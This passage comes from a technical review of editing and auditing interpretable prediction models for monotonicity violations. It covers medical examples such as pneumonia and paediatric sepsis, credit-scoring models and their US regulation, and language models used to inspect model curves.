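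The team deleted the effect of asthma. Wang and colleagues say that patients with asthma now get an average risk, which they call conservative because the true risk may be higher. It may be even more conservative than they intended, because the scores for asthma and no asthma average to zero over all patients. If asthma has a negative score, no asthma has a slightly positive one, so setting only the asthma score to zero would leave patients with asthma with a slightly lower score than the others.

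### Noise, treatment or a real signal

An odd stretch in a curve may be noise, an effect of treatment or something true about the disease, and each calls for a different response. Caruana and colleagues suggest checking the jump at 86 by training the model on other samples of patients to see if the jump comes back. If it doesn't, it was noise, and smoothing it is reasonable. Wang and colleagues report no such check before their edits.

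Even if the jump came back after retraining, that wouldn't show whether it was a treatment effect or a real signal, because both are in the data. Caruana and colleagues speculate that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, and Caruana warns in his slides that jumps at round numbers almost always have human or policy causes. If patients over 85 received less care, their death rate would reflect that, and the younger patients' scores could have been right. Raising the scores for ages 82 to 86 would then be a mistake. Checking this would require knowing what treatment each patient received.

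The sepsis edits rely instead on the physician's knowledge of how the body works, which is strong for broad trends, such as the danger of a high fever, and weaker for details. Wang and colleagues remove the peak at 96°F because there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. But the model predicts treatment, which can depend on things besides physiology, such as what else is wrong with the children who typically have that temperature.

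Editing a single curve may not remove a violation. The models in both examples were trained with ten pairwise terms, but Wang and colleagues describe only edits to single features. One of the pairs in Caruana's pneumonia model is age and cancer, and among patients with cancer that term is highest for the youngest and falls with age. So even if the age curve rises, predicted risk can still fall with age for some patients.

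### Missed cases and false alarms

The blood pressure edits are hard to justify as corrections of fact. Wang and colleagues think that readings below −20 and above 95 are mostly errors, and only 19 of the 5,000 children had a reading below −20. They raised the predicted risk at the low end and left the sudden rise at the high end alone. The evidence at both ends is about equally poor, and they made these choices because the physician would rather treat a healthy child than miss one with sepsis.

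Wang and colleagues say they would make different edits if missed cases were the lesser harm, and give prostate cancer screening as an example where false alarms are much riskier. A hospital can apply the same preference without editing the curve. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should act whenever the predicted risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The predictions remain estimates of what will happen, and the same standard applies to every patient, whereas the edited model applies the preference only where someone happened to notice something odd.

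On the other hand, a lower threshold increases false alarms even where the model is reliable, and it may still miss a child whose score is far too low. Raising the score only where the data are poor is a more targeted precaution. Isotonic regression doesn't quite suit that aim, because it lowers peaks as well as filling dips, so some children with high fevers end up with a lower score than before. Giving each bin the highest score reached up to that point would fill the dips without lowering anyone's score.

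### No measurement of patient outcomes

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge edits like these. If the age edit had caused an error for all 28 patients, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.0056. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the affected patients separately, but with so few, chance alone could produce anything from about 4 to 13 deaths if the true risk of death after age 100 were 30%. The tool also used training cases for this feedback, which slightly favours the original curve because the algorithm had fitted it to those same patients.

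More data of the same kind wouldn't help with treatment effects. The original asthma score is accurate for patients who received intensive care, so the repair makes the predictions for them worse. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether patients fare better when doctors use the edited model, and they say the real test is how an edited model performs in its intended use.

They wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model and that they planned a long-term study of how it performed there. There seems to be no published account of either. Wang's dissertation, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, describes GAM Changer as "deployed by Microsoft", but this refers to the editing tool, not the sepsis model.

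Newer sepsis models for children have had much more testing and still aren't ready for routine use. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) uses data from emergency departments in five health systems. Its models predict whether a child will develop sepsis in the next 48 hours, which avoids using treatment as the label, and the researchers tested them on patients from later years. PECARN, the paediatric emergency research network to which the five systems belong, says the models need trials in practice first. Open questions include how to deliver alerts without tiring out staff and what clinicians should do when one appears.

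### Language models that read the curves

Caruana's pneumonia model has 56 terms, and someone has to look through them to find the parts worth editing. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for this in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. They converted each curve to text, listing its intervals with a score and uncertainty range for each, and asked GPT-4 to point out anything abnormal. The whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so it processed one curve at a time and then combined the results into a ranked list.

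GPT-4 flagged that risk falls at heart rates of 170 to 200 and when creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, is above about 5. It gave more aggressive care and a shortage of data as possible reasons for the creatinine pattern. It also listed as surprising that risk falls as systolic blood pressure rises, but doctors would expect that in patients this ill because very low pressure is a well-known danger sign. Neither list of surprises that Lengerich and colleagues print includes asthma, perhaps because both cover only continuous measurements.

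The researchers had simplified the curves to save space, which can remove details needed to find errors. In their printed example, one interval covers ages 88.5 to 106, so the curve doesn't show the drop in risk after 100, and GPT-4 answered that risk rises monotonically with age.

GPT-4 also estimated that an average 82-year-old had a 57.2% chance of dying, and Lengerich and colleagues marked this as correct. That estimate is far too high for a dataset in which 11% of patients died. GPT-4 had converted the age score of 0.29 into a probability without adding the model's baseline. Adding it would bring the answer to about 14%. An older model, GPT-3.5, listed five surprises in a pneumonia model even though the researchers had never shown it that model.

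Later studies let language models query a predictive model themselves. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested how well language models could work out the rules of a hidden system from examples. The models tended either to overcomplicate the rules or to overlook part of them, and did better when they could choose their own inputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, on small neural networks trained on simulated patients with brain haemorrhage. In one network's training data, they under-recorded deaths among older women farmers to imitate families taking patients home to die. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs, and it did as well when it saw only the network's predictions as when it saw the weights.

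Liu and Yang ran a harder test on real patient data in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026). They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw: a reversed risk factor, a sudden step or a group with too low a predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times, using only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. All three misses involved the same reversed risk factor, which had the weakest effect of those reversed. A script written by the researchers, who knew what kinds of flaw to look for, found all 24, but the prompt for GPT-6 Astra had also named those three kinds.

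GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed, mostly because they described steps smaller than the check required. It listed about 17 problems per run for the unaltered models and about 10 for the altered ones. Someone who smoothed every reported step would make many edits that don't matter.

Liu and Yang also checked 601 unexpected relationships from the unaltered models against patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. After they removed relationships that also failed in the training data, 33% held up, about the same as for an ordinary statistical search. Checking against new patients helps identify patterns caused by noise, and Wang's edits would have benefited from a similar check. It would not have flagged the asthma pattern, because the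 same pattern would appear in new patients who received the same care.

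## Credit models: a reversed direction and a pattern that experts dispute

Lenders, like doctors, know in advance which way many features should move a prediction. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in explainable machine learning and encouraged participants to make their models monotonic in 16 features of its credit data. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary neural network on the same data and checked whether it followed the expected directions anyway.

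### A GAM that imitates a neural network

Unlike a GAM, a neural network has no curve for each feature that people can inspect. The FICO network passes 24 features through two layers of 512 units, and each unit combines all its inputs. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a GAM to imitate the network and read the GAM's curves.

They first trained the network on the real outcomes, then ran it on the training cases and recorded its log-odds for each one. Finally, they trained the GAM on the same cases, with the network's log-odds in place of the outcomes, to minimise

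$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^{(t)})-h_0-\sum_{j} h_j(x_j^{(t)})\Big)^2.$$

Here $F(x^{(t)})$ is the network's log-odds for case $t$, $T$ is the number of cases, $h_0$ is a constant and $h_j$ is the GAM's curve for feature $j$. The GAM is fitted without the real outcomes, so its curves describe the network rather than the borrowers. As a test, Tan and colleagues took data on bicycle rentals, added one to the rental figure whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained their network. The humidity curve of the GAM fitted to this network had a bump over the same range.

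The GAM imitated the network closely on the FICO data. Its log-odds typically differed from the network's by about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% risk into 54%, and both models had an AUC of about 0.79. The GAM matched the network much less closely on data from the online lender LendingClub, where its loan scores typically differed from the network's by 1.7 points. The network's own error was typically 1.9 points.

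Such a GAM also hides some interactions. Tan and colleagues tried the method on an artificial function that includes the terms $x_2^3 + x_1x_2$, with both features between −1 and 1. Because $x_1$ averages zero, the product term averages out and the GAM's curve for $x_2$ shows only $x_2^3$, which never falls. But when $x_1$ is −0.75, raising $x_2$ from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the sum of the two terms from 0.25 to −0.25. A curve without dips therefore doesn't rule out violations of monotonicity, and the same is true of a partial dependence plot.

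### The reversed feature

Fifteen of the 16 features moved the prediction in the expected direction. The exception was "Months Since Most Recent Trade Open", where a trade is a credit account. Predicted risk should fall as more time passes since a person last opened an account, but the GAM's curve rises throughout. Partial dependence and averaged SHAP values also gave rising curves, so this error could have been found without the GAM.

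Tan and colleagues then checked the network directly by varying this one feature in every case. The predicted risk rose with the number of months in 70% of the cases, which confirms the violation. The other 30% did not follow the pattern, a difference that the GAM's single curve can't show.

Tan and colleagues don't investigate the cause. One possible cause is overlap with another feature, the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months. Anyone who has opened an account in that time has a short gap since the latest one. The network could therefore capture the risk of new accounts through the count, and the effect it learns for the gap would reflect only what the count doesn't explain.

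Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for each account opened in the past year and 0.01 for each month since the latest one. An applicant who has opened three accounts, the latest two months ago, gets 1.22. An applicant who has opened none for 30 months gets 0.30. Applicants with a longer gap since their latest account generally get lower risk from this model, as FICO expects. But if two applicants differ only in the gap, the model assigns higher risk to the one with the longer gap.

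This is an error only if the experts were comparing applicants who are alike in everything else, as a monotonic constraint does. If they were describing applicants in general, the invented model's predictions are consistent with their view. The reversed direction could even be partly right, because among people with no new accounts in the past year, those with a gap of many years may have little recent history for a lender to judge.

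The overlap also weakens the direct check, which includes impossible applicants who opened three accounts in the past year but none for 40 months. The GAM was trained only on real applicants and its curve rises too, so impossible cases are probably not the whole explanation. A better check would include only people with no new accounts and vary the gap only above 12 months. Retraining the network without the count of new accounts would show whether the reversal disappears. Tan and colleagues report neither test and don't attempt a repair.

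### Seven data scientists and one curve

FICO's list gave the direction to expect. Wang and colleagues found less agreement when they asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer, their tool for editing curves by hand, on a model of LendingClub loans. The model uses 18 features to predict whether an applicant will repay on time. All seven data scientists built GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media.

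The predicted chance of repayment falls as the debt-to-income ratio goes from 8% to 40%, as one would expect, but it rises between 0 and 3% and stays level up to 8%. Five of the seven experts said the rise made sense, because applicants with almost no debt probably have little experience with loans. They still disagreed about what to do with the rise.

| Participant | Field | Response to the rise | Reason |
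|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Finance | Kept the trend but smoothed it | Small bumps looked like overfitting |
| P2 | Finance | No edit reported | Retraining is more objective than editing by hand |
| P3 | Finance | Raised the low end to the level stretch | The curve should be monotonic, and other features reflect inexperience |
| P4 | Healthcare | Uncomfortable with raising it | Would ask finance experts first |
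| P7 | Finance | Raised the low end to the level stretch | The model shouldn't punish people with no debt |

P3 gave the number of open accounts as an example of a feature that would reflect inexperience. This reason doesn't quite justify editing the curve by hand. The algorithm fitted all the curves together, so the rise at low ratios is roughly what remains after accounting for the other features. Raising the low end by hand doesn't change the other curves, so they can't make up for the lost information. If P3 retrained the model with a monotonic constraint, the other curves could adjust.

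P7's reason is about fairness, so it would hold even if people with no debt really did default more often.

The two edits are weak evidence of what data scientists would do unprompted, because participants had a list of suggested tasks that included raising the score for low ratios. Wang and colleagues told them the list was only a guide, though, and three of the five evidently felt free to ignore that item or do something else.

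Nobody tested whether inexperience explains the rise. A simple test would be to split applicants with low ratios by length of credit history. If the rise appeared only among people with short histories, inexperience would be a likely cause. The rise could also come from a data fault, like the dip in the diabetes model, if some applicants have a ratio near zero only because the lender had no record of their debts.

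### For and against editing by hand

All seven participants had found counterintuitive patterns in their own models, and P7 said these mostly concerned the direction of a feature's effect. P5 and P6 found editing curves natural because they already revised models with physicians or business partners. P2 wanted to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. P3 was willing to fix obvious errors but worried about abuse: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

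That worry applies to current practice too, because most participants already changed their models in less direct ways. P5 removed features whose curves looked wrong to experts. At P7's company, a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which features to keep. P2 trained several models with different settings and chose an accurate one that showed the expected trends.

P2's approach has the advantage that every curve still has to fit the data, so nobody can draw an arbitrary one. But it can remove only patterns that vary between training runs, and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would probably appear in every version. Choosing among models may also leave no record of the rejected ones, whereas GAM Changer records every edit. P3 thought this history would be useful when writing documentation for auditors.

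The only evidence about new cases is P1's recollection, given without figures, that enforcing monotonicity and removing small bumps had improved the accuracy of models in use. The participants had answered an advertisement on the message board of a GAM library, so they were probably more interested in editing such models than most data scientists.

### Reasons for rejected applicants

In their jobs, P3 and P7 had to remove strange patterns from models because US lenders must explain their refusals. Lenders usually do this in an adverse action notice, a letter that states the decision and the reasons for it. P7 also mentioned applicants who phone and expect an immediate explanation, which is easier to give if the model's curves make sense.

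The requirement is part of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it denies the application, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A lender can't merely say that the applicant's score was too low.

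The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes an acceptable way to choose the reasons. For each feature, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people whose total was at or just above the passing score. The features with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. This is easy with a GAM because each curve gives the points directly.

Suppose an applicant with no debt gets −0.20 for the debt-to-income ratio, people who barely passed get 0.10 on average, and the applicant's shortfall is smaller on every other feature. The lender would then give "debt-to-income ratio" as the main reason for the refusal. The commentary allows this wording, since a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must also disclose the real reason even if the applicant doesn't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

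But a person with no debt who reads "debt-to-income ratio" in a notice will probably think the lender has made a mistake. A person with a ratio of 3% might pay off their remaining debt and get a lower score next time. If the curve is monotonic, applicants can tell from the feature's name what would help them. Lenders therefore have a practical reason to want monotonic models, although a notice can be lawful even if the model isn't monotonic.

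### What federal rules require in 2026

The current text of Regulation B doesn't support Tan and colleagues' claim that regulations on credit scoring prescribe monotonic relationships for some features. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally allows lenders to consider any information they obtain, as long as they don't use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis such as race or sex. Neither this section nor the one on notices requires a score to move in a particular direction with debt, income or missed payments.

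The closest thing to such a requirement concerns age. A statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age, but it must give people aged 62 or older at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. Even this does not require monotonicity, because the score can rise and fall with age below 62.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes. The amendments eliminate the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. They also narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the reasons for a refusal.

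Lenders have less official advice on how to explain decisions made by complex algorithms since the CFPB withdrew its circular on adverse action notices for such decisions in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They must still give specific reasons, because the regulation itself requires it.

Bank supervisors don't require monotonicity either. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It suggests interpretability measures as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. Where a design relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance recommends evaluating that judgement by comparing predictions with real outcomes, which would be a sensible test for curves edited by hand.

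But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. Another of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank's own auditors may still ask for monotonic curves, which are easy to check and to justify in documentation.

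### Improvements that should never count against a person

P7's wish not to punish people with no debt fits a broader principle. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) argue that some features should never count against a person who is otherwise identical to another, whatever the pattern in the data. They call this principle deontological because it is a rule about how to treat each individual rather than a goal for group outcomes.

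One of their examples uses data on 27,234 law students. They trained a neural network to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam, based on the student's university grades and law school admission test (LSAT) score. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, the network rates those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. If a law school used the network to award scholarships, some applicants would miss out on one because their grades were better.

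Wang and Gupta point out that accurate data can produce such a pattern. For example, if a large university gave every student a 2.7, the model's prediction at 2.7 would mostly reflect that university's students. Wang and Gupta would still impose the constraint, because the applicant with a 3.5 has done nothing to deserve a lower score. A GAM with monotonic constraints on both features had a test accuracy of 94.97%, compared with 94.89% without them.

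They also used records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. An unconstrained GAM with two features predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on their payments than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind, so the drop was probably noise. A constraint removed the drop, and test accuracy went from 81.55% to 81.60%.

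The result was less favourable when Wang and Gupta used all 24 features and constrained the six that record late payments. Test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attribute this to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But the test set contained about 6,000 people, so the constrained model made about 70 more errors. If both models were tested on the same people, chance would rarely produce such a gap unless their predictions differed for more than a thousand of them. The constraint itself may therefore have reduced accuracy.

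A rule about individuals doesn't guarantee equal results for groups. Suppose a college's model never gives a student from a poorer school a lower score than a student from a richer school with the same hours of extracurricular activities. Students from richer schools can still have a higher average score if they do more activities. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on the difference, provided that scores are never negative:

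$$E[f\mid \text{richer}] \le C\,E[f\mid \text{poorer}].$$

$C$ is the largest ratio, at any number of hours, between the share of richer-school students with those hours and the share of poorer-school students with them. Suppose each student from a richer school is replaced with one from a poorer school who has the same hours. By the constraint, no score falls. The replacements have the richer group's mix of hours, so their average score is at most $C$ times the poorer group's average. If $C$ is 1.5, then the richer group's average score can be at most 1.5 times the poorer group's. Equal group averages don't guarantee that the constraint holds, because a model can have them and still score many individuals in the wrong order.

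For the debt-to-income ratio, the fairness argument conflicts with accuracy if the rise at low ratios is real. Raising these applicants' scores would then lead lenders to approve more people who can't repay, and default harms them as well as the lender. Constraining this ratio alone might also fail to help the people P7 had in mind, because the retrained model could still penalise people with no debt for having few open accounts. Wang and Gupta warn that the method is fully effective only if developers identify and constrain all the relevant features.

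## Loan models searched automatically for violations

The data scientists who tried GAM Changer could judge a feature's effect from one curve. In most other models, the curve's shape differs from one applicant to the next, and the average can look right when some of the curves are wrong. Suppose a model predicts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, which should rise with income:

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
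|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second applicant | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

The average rises at every step, so a partial dependence plot shows nothing wrong. But the second applicant's curve falls throughout, and this person would lose ten percentage points by earning more. The average hides this because the first applicant's curve rises more steeply. Opposite effects can also cancel out completely. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) point out in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that a flat plot may mean that a feature has no effect or that it pushes different groups in opposite directions.

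### Scoring thousands of curves

Drawing every individual curve avoids the averaging but produces far too many plots to read. With $n$ applicants and $d$ features there are $nd$ curves, and the number of plots grows with $nd^2$ if each covers a pair of features. A German loan dataset with 1,000 applicants and seven numeric features gives 7,000 single-feature curves. Inouye and colleagues therefore wrote a program, Automated Dependence Plots, that scores the curves and shows the user the worst one.

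The score is the distance to the closest monotonic curve, as in the earlier example with five severity groups. For the second applicant, the closest curve that never falls is a flat line at 0.35, so the squared differences add up to 0.05² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.005. The first applicant's curve and the average curve both score zero.

This only works if the user specifies whether the curve should rise or fall. Inouye and colleagues describe the comparison set as all monotonic curves. If that set includes falling curves, the second applicant's curve fits perfectly and also scores zero. A search for the "least monotonic" curve would then find dips but miss complete reversals, such as the one in the FICO network.

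The program can also change several features at once. It starts from a real applicant $x_0$ and moves in a direction $v$, a list of numbers that sets how fast each feature changes. The search looks for the applicant and direction with the highest score:

$$(v^*,x_0^*)=\arg\max_{v,\,x_0}\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\int_a^b L\big(f(x_0+tv),\,h(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Here $t$ is the distance moved, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for a single curve. If $v$ is zero for every feature except income, the plot is an ordinary individual curve.

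There are infinitely many directions, so the program uses a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time and never goes back. It first finds the single feature with the highest score. Then it picks two features, rotates the direction between them through a range of angles and keeps the best result. It repeats this until the score stops improving, and a limit on the number of changing features keeps the plot readable. In one test, the search found a curve with a score of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions scored 0.0007. On artificial models with a known worst direction, the search found it in 97 to 100% of trials.

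In the main loan example, the search picks one application and a line along which the loan amount and the applicant's age change together. The plot shows the model's score along this line next to the closest monotonic curve. A bend in this plot is harder to interpret than one in a single-feature plot. Suppose a larger loan always lowers the score and greater age always raises it, but age matters mostly up to 40. Along a line where both increase, the score can rise and then fall even though the model is monotonic in each feature.

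A fall in the score counts as a violation if every feature that changes moves in its favourable direction. If the applicant made the same changes one at a time, at least one of them must lower the score. Changing several features together therefore reveals no new kind of violation, but it can combine small falls into a larger one and reach combinations of feature values that no single-feature curve passes through.

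Inouye and colleagues also used the score to choose between models. On the German data, they trained a neural network and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and a set of boosted trees. All three had a test accuracy of about 62%. For each model, they searched the single-feature curves of 100 applicants. The worst curves of the two tree models were nearly monotonic, but the neural network's worst curve was far from monotonic. Partial dependence plots did not show the neural network's problem, and neither did individual curves sorted by variance, a common way to rank them.

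This comparison is about how the plots were sorted, because the winning plots were also individual curves. Sorting by variance favours features with a large effect, even if their curves never dip. Choosing one of the tree models is an easy fix when accuracy is equal, but Inouye and colleagues don't test whether the chosen model predicts better for new applicants.

In another experiment, Inouye and colleagues imagined a bank that wants to use its model on a new kind of customer. They trained a neural network on the 884 loans above 1,000 marks, then searched for the worst curve among these and among the 116 smaller loans. The two worst curves were about equally bad, which they found reassuring. But the worst of 116 curves will usually be milder than the worst of 884, so the comparison favored the smaller loans.

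### A solver that proposes pairs of applicants

Sharma and Wehrheim search for violating pairs directly and don't draw curves at all. They distinguish four versions of monotonicity, which differ in what else may change between the two applicants:

| Version | Features that stay equal or rise | All other features |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One | Stay the same |
| Strong | One | May change in any way |
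| Weak group | Several | Stay the same |
| Strong group | Several | May change in any way |

In every version, the prediction must not fall. Under the strong version for income, an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars must never get a smaller loan than one who earns 39,000, whatever their debts. If two applicants have equal incomes, each earns at least as much as the other, so neither may get a smaller loan. A strongly monotonic model can therefore use only income to set the loan.

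A developer can easily test the strong version by accident, by drawing random pairs of people from the data and counting how often the one with the higher income gets the lower prediction. Alif and Afrin (2026) tried this in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, using census data and a neural network that is monotonic by construction. About 29% of the pairs appeared to be violations, the same share as for an ordinary network. The people in each pair differed in many other ways, so the count mostly measured how much the other features affected the predictions.

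Sharma and Wehrheim's method treats the model as a black box, meaning that it can run the model but not look inside. It works in a loop:

1. Run the model on many inputs, about 90% of them random and the rest from the training data, and record its answers.
2. Train a decision tree on these answers as a readable stand-in for the model.
3. Translate the tree into logical conditions and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that there are none. The conditions describe two applicants who break the monotonicity rule.
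4. Run the real model on the pair that the solver proposes. If its predictions are in the wrong order, the search has found a violation.
5. If not, add the two applicants and the model's real answers to the tree's training data, and train the tree again.

For the toy bank described earlier, the solver returns the pair with contract lengths of 9 and 10. This pair is certain to be a violation because the tree it searched is the model itself. If the tree were a stand-in for the model, the pair would only be a possible violation until it was tested on the real model.

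Retraining the tree after every failed suggestion would be slow, so the program first uses the solver to find more pairs. It can exclude a value that the solver has already used, which tends to produce near-copies with a contract length of 8, then 7. It can also reverse one of the tree's conditions, which leads the solver to a different branch.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models with nine learning algorithms on ten datasets and tested them for weak group monotonicity. Their solver-based method found violations in 68 models. Adaptive random testing, which favours random pairs unlike those it has already chosen, found them in 58, and a standard tool that generates random tests found them in 42. The solver-based method was the fastest on every model.

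The solver-based method helps most when violations are rare. One of the nine algorithms, LightGBM, can train under monotonic constraints and was supposed to produce only monotonic models. The solver-based method still found violations in two of its ten models, after retraining the stand-in tree an average of 35 times for one and 18 for the other. Neither random method found any. Where violations are common, random tests may be enough. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) reports that when ten tree-based models were tested at 10,000 random points each, between 0.6% and 35% of the points revealed a violation.

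The random methods did better in nine cases, all on two datasets where the models had low accuracy. Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the stand-in trees imitated these models poorly. Together, the three methods found violations in at least 77 of the 90 models.

Some of these violations may be due to faults in the rules. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the expected directions from earlier work and their own assumptions. In the census data, they expected the prediction of a high income to rise with age. Alif and Afrin use the same data but leave age unconstrained because income doesn't rise steadily with age.

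Eight of the ten logistic regression models had violations. With two possible outcomes, logistic regression gives each feature one weight and cannot produce a dip, so a violation means that the weight has the opposite sign from the one the rule implies. The reversal could be harmful, like the asthma weight, or a side effect of overlapping features, or the rule itself could be wrong.

The method also compares predicted classes, such as "medium" and "high", rather than the scores behind them, so it misses any drop in score that doesn't change the class. This may not matter to a lender that uses the model only to approve or refuse loans, but it would matter to one that sets interest rates from the score.

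### Retraining a network on its own violations

A violating pair can also serve as training data. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) presents COMET, a tool that uses pairs this way. COMET works on ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. A solver can represent such a network exactly, so COMET needs no stand-in.

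Searching for any pair of inputs that violates monotonicity is slow. It took 48 minutes for one feature in a small network that predicts cars' fuel economy. COMET instead starts from one training case and varies only the features in which the prediction should be monotonic, which takes seconds and keeps the search closer to real cases. If the prediction should rise with these features, the solver searches their lower values for the highest prediction above the case's own, and their higher values for the lowest prediction below it.

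COMET then assigns outcomes to these inputs, which have no true ones, adds them to the training data and trains the network again. Suppose a network predicts a price of $220,000 for a three-room house, $240,000 for the same house with two rooms and $200,000 with four. COMET labels all three with the average, $220,000, which pulls the curve towards a flat line. For yes-or-no predictions, COMET gives the new inputs the outcome of the original case.

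On average, retraining removed 62% of the violations that the solver found using test cases, but the results varied widely. In a model of heart disease, the number of test cases with a violation fell from 49 to 7 for resting blood pressure alone, but only from 60 to 40 for blood pressure and cholesterol together. In a model that predicts high incomes from census data, the number fell from 84 to 0 for working hours and from 1,903 to 700 for capital gains.

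Retraining also made some predictions more accurate. The squared error for Boston house prices fell from 14.4 to 11.7 when Sivaraman and colleagues retrained with violations of the rule that prices fall as the crime rate rises, though this improvement was about as large as the variation between their three splits of the data. Accuracy on the census data, which is the closest to lending, stayed at 84%. When they picked the version of the network with the fewest monotonicity violations instead of the one with the lowest error, its final predictions were worse than without retraining.

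Since retraining leaves some violations, COMET has a second part that removes them all. It replaces each prediction with

$$f^{u}(x)=\max\{f(x') : x'_i\le x_i \text{ for } i\in S,\ \ x'_k=x_k \text{ for } k\notin S\},$$

where $S$ is the set of features with which the prediction should rise. In words, an applicant gets the highest score that the network would give to anyone with the same or a lower income who is otherwise identical. If the applicant's income rises, the set of people in this comparison only gets larger, so its maximum cannot fall. Sivaraman and colleagues call this the upper envelope. A lower envelope does the reverse and takes the lowest score at the same or a higher income.

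Like isotonic regression, an envelope cannot restore a reversed trend. The second applicant in the opening example would get 0.40 at every income from the upper envelope and 0.30 from the lower one. COMET uses whichever envelope has the smaller error on the training data, but for this applicant the choice could determine whether the loan is approved.

The envelopes changed accuracy very little. On the fuel data, the squared error was 9.3 without an envelope and between 9.2 and 9.6 with one, depending on the features. The main drawback is that the solver has to run for every prediction, which took a few seconds for networks with 12 units per layer and longer for larger ones.

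Alif and Afrin use violations differently, in networks that several parties train together without sharing their data. During training, they penalise a network wherever its slope has the wrong sign. A search program regularly looks for new violations and adds them to the points where the penalty applies. These points don't need invented outcomes, because the penalty depends only on the slope.

One of the datasets is the German loan data, with the rules that a larger or longer loan should never improve an applicant's rating. Networks trained without the penalty broke at least one rule on an average of 7.3% of the possible inputs. Pooling the data made little difference, with an average of 7.7%. With the penalty and the search, the average fell below 0.05%, and the AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original.

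### Unrealistic applicants and misleading plots

A search for the worst curve often leads to impossible cases, where the training data don't constrain the predictions. In the French car insurance data that Xin and colleagues use, for example, drivers' ages and the number of years since they got their licence have a correlation of 0.92, so setting everyone's age to 20 produces drivers who got their licence before they were born.

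Inouye and colleagues address this by estimating how common each combination of features is in the training data and cutting off the plot where combinations become too rare. Their estimate assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which real data may not follow. The cut-off can also hide violations that affect unusual but real applicants.

Alif and Afrin's figures show how much the choice of inputs matters. In the German data, the ordinary networks broke a rule on 7.3% of the possible inputs but for only 2.0% of the applicants in the test set. Alif and Afrin call neither figure the right one, since that depends on where people will use the model. A bank that lends only to its usual customers could reasonably look at the 2.0% figure, while one that plans to expand should worry about the 7.3%.

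Accumulated local effects, another kind of average curve, avoid most unrealistic inputs by keeping each changed value close to the true one. To draw the curve for income, a program divides incomes into narrow bands. For each band, it takes only the people whose income falls there, changes their income from the bottom of the band to the top, and averages the resulting changes in their predictions. It then plots the running total of these averages from band to band.

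This solves only part of the problem, because the curve is still an average. If applicants like the two in the opening example were equally common in every band, their changes of +0.20 and −0.05 would average +0.075, and the curve would rise. Xin and colleagues also note that the curve is valid only within each band. The changes at low and high incomes come from different people, so the whole curve doesn't show how the prediction would change for one person whose income rose a lot.

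The reliance on unrealistic inputs also allows deception. Xin and colleagues show that someone can build a model that treats real people differently from the artificial cases used to compute a partial dependence plot. When they did this with the insurance data and with data on reoffending, the plots for age became nearly flat, although the models kept almost all their original predictions. This doesn't require strong correlations, since the altered model left about 92% of predictions unchanged in a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3.

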